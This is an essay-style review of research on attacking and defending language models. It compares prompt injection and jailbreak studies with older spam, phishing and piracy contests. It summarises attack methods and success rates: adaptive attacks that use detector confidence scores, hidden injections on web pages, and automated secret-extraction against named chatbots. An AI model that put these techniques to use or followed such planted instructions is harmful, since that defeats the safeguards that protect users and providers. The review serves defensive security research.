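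*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models then went back to weaker tests. Many teams tried their defences on a fixed list of known malicious prompts, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, using the method they thought most likely to work against each and plenty of computing power. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero.

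| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% (as low as 1% with fixed attacks) |
| Adds an optimised instruction to the prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% (2% with fixed attacks) |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
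| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden test on the model | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MELON's two figures show that keeping its design secret gave little protection in this case. An attacker who knew nothing about the design still succeeded three times in four.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the contestants as a group succeeded in all of them. The group's success is weak evidence of how likely any one attacker was to succeed. If each of 500 people had an independent 1 percent chance of defeating a defence, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99.3 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). But one success may be enough if the person who finds the method shares it.

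The study's attackers also had advantages that many real attackers lack. For example, when attacking a detector, the attack program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten, and did not measure how hard it was.

Later tests found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) recorded the most successful attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Attack success rates therefore depend on the attacker's effort as well as on the defence.

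### Defences outside the model

Some defenders have responded by relying less on the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by setting the structure of the command before inserting the text, so that the text could no longer run as a command, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so newer defences instead put a separate program between the model and its tools. This program checks each action, such as sending an email or making a payment, against fixed rules.

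Narisetty and colleagues tested one of these systems, Progent, with a small open-weight model doing simulated banking and office tasks. A standard attack succeeded in 25.8 percent of cases without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. An attack written to get round Progent succeeded in only 2.6 percent. This second attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the standard one, and the researchers partly concede this. Their company makes security tools of this type. With Progent, the share of tasks that the model completed while under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

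Two other papers from 2026 have similar results. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model attacked nine set-ups meant to stop secrets from leaking, revising its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check on the model's output, written in ordinary code, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But that defender knew which secrets to protect, whereas nobody can list every piece of dangerous advice in advance.

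*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a proven guarantee for actions and test results for a defence of text. No attacker in its tests authorised a forbidden action. The text defence held against 87 percent of adaptive attacks and 94 percent of fixed ones. The margin of error on the 87 percent figure runs from 70 to 95 percent, so the test was too small to show whether adapting helped the attacker.

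Designers still report success with defences that inspect text. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reported a higher detection rate when attackers reworded jailbreaks to look less like known ones, perhaps because the rewording disrupted other features of the prompt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reported that its defence had the lowest attack success of those compared, without refusing more often. But the designers ran these tests themselves, and the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their designers' tests.

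### What real attackers do

Adaptive tests measure what a capable attacker could do, but real attackers may do something much simpler. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

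*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) goes too far in describing these pages as having evaded the detector, because the company had experts examine the pages its detector could not confidently classify.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few tries as possible. The winning team used 320 tries but was the last to submit an entry, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the number of tries, which would make the winners' attack the more efficient one even if it took far more human work.

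More recent work has not overturned the finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence that real intruders have used gradients to evade a network's intrusion detector. Outsiders rarely have access to a deployed model's gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed publicised "real-world" cases and discounted some because academics had carried them out without malice. But a successful attack may never be reported, and Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by admitting that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

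The finding is less reassuring for language models. People can attack them with ordinary writing, so an attacker who only guesses is a more serious threat to a chatbot than to an image classifier. Nasr and colleagues considered gradient methods still unreliable against language models, and their human contestants did better than the automated search.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections in circulation

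For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. With the threshold set to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary requests, retraining a detector every week on new examples it had labelled itself cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 to 0.3 percent. This worked because the jailbreaks in circulation changed slowly enough that the detector could usually recognise new ones and learn from them.

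These results are evidence of concept drift more than of co-evolution. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector. Some jailbreaks may have changed in response to chatbot updates, but none changed in response to the detector whose errors the study counts.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, dispute that jailbreaking is an escalating arms race. They gathered 2.2 million chatbot conversations and compared those in which the user wrote something toxic with the rest. The toxic conversations were hardly more complex on measures such as length, vocabulary and readability. In the one collection with dates over a long period, users' messages stayed about as toxic and as complex, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023. Creo and colleagues attribute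 this drop to updates to the models.

Their definition of a jailbreak is crude because it counts any conversation in which both sides wrote something toxic. It would include an exchange of insults but miss a polite, successful request for help with a weapon. By this definition, about a third of the toxic conversations were successful jailbreaks. If simple methods succeed that often, users have little reason to devise complicated ones, so the lack of escalation may show only that the defences were not yet forcing users to improve their methods.

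Prompt injection on the web changes even more slowly. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections. Of the pages from the web crawl that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection in that copy. Both percentages probably overstate how static the practice is, because the search relied on a list of known phrases and missed injections removed before the crawl.

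About 70 percent of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, much like the hidden text in spam, but their purpose was often different. Website owners had placed most of the injections found in the web crawl, and many were meant to protect the site's content or expose automated visitors. A shop that plants such an instruction against a price-collecting agent is on the blocking side, although it uses the attacker's technique.

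The injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models in four formats, each time asking for a summary of the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. Small models did so 8 percent of the time when given plain text, which lacked the clues that a passage was hidden.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its expert testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests, in every system they examined. But finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert time with one model as with another released six months earlier. In February 2025, Anthropic publicly challenged people to get past new classifiers and obtain answers to eight forbidden questions. Four of the 339 participants completed the challenge, one of them with a universal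 jailbreak.

Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against its Claude Opus 4.5 model in coding tasks. An adaptive attack program succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, the figures for ten and a hundred attempts would be 38 and 99 percent. The slower rise suggests that some targets were much harder than others.

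### Lessons that carry over

In both fields, fixed test sets make a defence look stronger than it is. Researchers usually test a classifier by setting aside part of a data collection, which assumes that future data will resemble the collection. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain the problem by who moves first. If attackers commit to a method before the defender trains the model, the defender can collect examples of the method and learn to recognise them. A fixed list of attacks gives the defender this advantage, but a real attacker can wait for the defence and then respond. Likewise, on Ling-Spam, a filter that caught most of the original spam caught none once the modelled sender had added words.

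Old attacks also continue alongside new ones. Nine months after training, Piet and colleagues' detector still caught about 94 percent of jailbreaks without being updated, and phishers were still using decades-old tricks. If a developer dropped protection against old jailbreaks to make room for protection against new ones, the old ones would probably return, as happened with some spam. Fixed test sets are still useful for checking that a system blocks old attacks, though passing them shows little about how it handles new ones.

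Measures around the classifier can matter as much as the classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence as a series of layers. The first layers stop large-scale attacks such as repeated probing, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the end. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues similarly note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that academics often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger systems.

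Anthropic's figures suggest that an attacker stopped after ten tries would succeed about half as often as one allowed a hundred. A provider can limit jailbreakers' attempts by closing their accounts, and can make new accounts harder to get by asking for a payment card or proof of identity. These measures would not affect people who plant injections on web pages, because they need no account with the provider. Some of them could be taken to court, but the evidence on legal deterrence comes from file sharing, where the effects of legal action varied and sometimes faded.

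Displacement probably happens in machine learning too. If fixed rules stop a model from making an unauthorised payment, the attacker can try to do harm through actions the rules allow, or persuade the user to approve the payment. Narisetty and colleagues warn that users who must approve many actions will tire of checking them. British banks faced a similar problem when card security improved and criminals persuaded more customers to send the money themselves.

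### Where the older contests are a poor guide

Researchers have different incentives from the attackers in the four contests. A spammer adopts a new trick if it makes money, while a researcher can publish one that no criminal would find worthwhile. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning among 1,549 at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. A published attack is therefore good evidence that a defence has a weakness, but poor evidence that anyone will soon exploit it.

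Publication may also change what real attackers do. Creo and colleagues warn that ordinary users could copy sophisticated jailbreaks from academic papers before defenders are ready for them. Addressing this kind of concern, Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their methods would do more harm, because developers would go on trusting defences that don't work. Both could be right, since researchers can publish their results but withhold working examples until developers have had time to respond.

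A miss rate that is acceptable for spam is too high for requests for dangerous help. If blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as letting spam through, a filter should block a message only when the probability of spam is above 91 percent. If helping someone make a weapon is 1,000 times as bad as refusing an innocent request, then by the same formula a chatbot should refuse whenever the probability of misuse is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. Nearly all the people refused near that threshold would be innocent, many of them students or scientists. The developer of a general chatbot therefore faces a harsher trade-off than the maker of a spam filter, and cannot rely on reacting after the first successful attack.

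When a company runs a model on its own servers, one update protects every user at once, as the fall in toxic replies in June 2023 suggests. Many mail servers, by contrast, kept running old versions of SpamAssassin. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so a separate detector can keep up with new jailbreaks more easily.

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives up this advantage. Anyone can keep the old version and run it without the filters others have built around it. The closest parallel is file sharing, where a single unprotected copy could supply everyone. Copyright holders could at least offer a better legal service, but a better model would not satisfy someone who wanted the old one because it gives dangerous help.

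Finally, some researchers want guarantees that cover every attack of a certain type. In the method called robust optimisation, the designer chooses the model's parameters w to minimise

Σᵢ max L(w, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ its correct label and L the size of the model's error. The maximum is over every change δ within a set limit, such as altering no pixel by more than a small amount. The model therefore trains on the worst permitted version of each example. Nasr and colleagues say that, of the ways of training on attacks, only this one gave image classifiers meaningful robustness, and then only against the kinds of change used in training. Where a designer can prove that no permitted change alters the answer, the guarantee holds however clever the attacker is.

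None of the four contests produced a defence guaranteed to stop every method of getting the contested resource. Chip cards came closest, but they did nothing against remote fraud. A guarantee about a model's actions is similarly limited, since it doesn't prevent, for example, a misleading summary or an action that the rules should have forbidden but didn't.

### AI on both sides

Automation may speed up both attack and defence. The attacking model in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* got Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 to reveal all their secrets within ten rounds, with only their default safeguards active. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed them all. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found that two automated adaptive attacks defeated static defences, and proposed a defence that learns from each attack it meets.

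A faster cycle does not necessarily favour either side. Suppose attackers need 30 days to defeat each version of a defence, and defenders need 10 days to notice and repair it. The system is then open to attack for 10 days in every 40, or 25 percent of the time. If both sides become ten times faster, the share is still 25 percent. If only the attackers speed up, it rises to 10 days in every 13, or 77 percent. Defenders may find it harder to speed up, because they have to learn that an attack has happened, which already takes banks months, and check that a repair does not block innocent users.

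The evidence for a shorter cycle so far comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the attacker, the defender or both. On the public web, many injections stayed in place for at least a year. Most were written by website owners with little reason to keep improving them, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a determined attacker with an AI agent would adapt.

### Is the analogy useful?

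The argument for the analogy is that researchers lost time by forgetting it. Biggio and Roli complain that researchers working on deep networks rediscovered problems already explored in studies of spam and malware. Nasr and colleagues likewise complain that researchers working on language models repeated mistakes made earlier with image classifiers. Anyone who had expected attackers to adapt to a defence, as spammers did, would have distrusted a success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks.

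*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) takes the analogy further than the evidence allows when it describes contests with adaptive opponents as a "non-convergent arms race". It cites Dalvi and colleagues for the idea that such contests have no fixed equilibrium, but the cycle in their repeated game is weak evidence for this, and later models of similar contests have equilibria.

Gilmer and colleagues make the strongest case against borrowing the idea of a contest between attackers and defenders without its particulars. They argue that most papers on defending against adversarial examples had studied toy games unconnected to any real security problem. The typical paper limited the attacker to changes too small for a person to notice, without naming any attacker who would have to accept that limit. They exempt research on spam and malware detection, because it had realistic reasons for the limits it placed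 on attackers.

One of their own examples comes from file sharing. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get it past a program that looks for copyrighted video. The viewers will put up with a cropped picture, or one filmed from a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. A detector that withstands invisible changes to the video would do little to stop such a stream.

Tests on language models meet part of this objection, because they usually let the attacker write anything and count an attack as successful only if it obtains forbidden help or triggers an unwanted action. The tests rarely account for what an attack costs, what the attacker gains, or how likely the attacker is to lose an account. Those factors explained much of what happened in the four older contests, and a developer could start to measure them from its records of banned accounts and repeated attempts.
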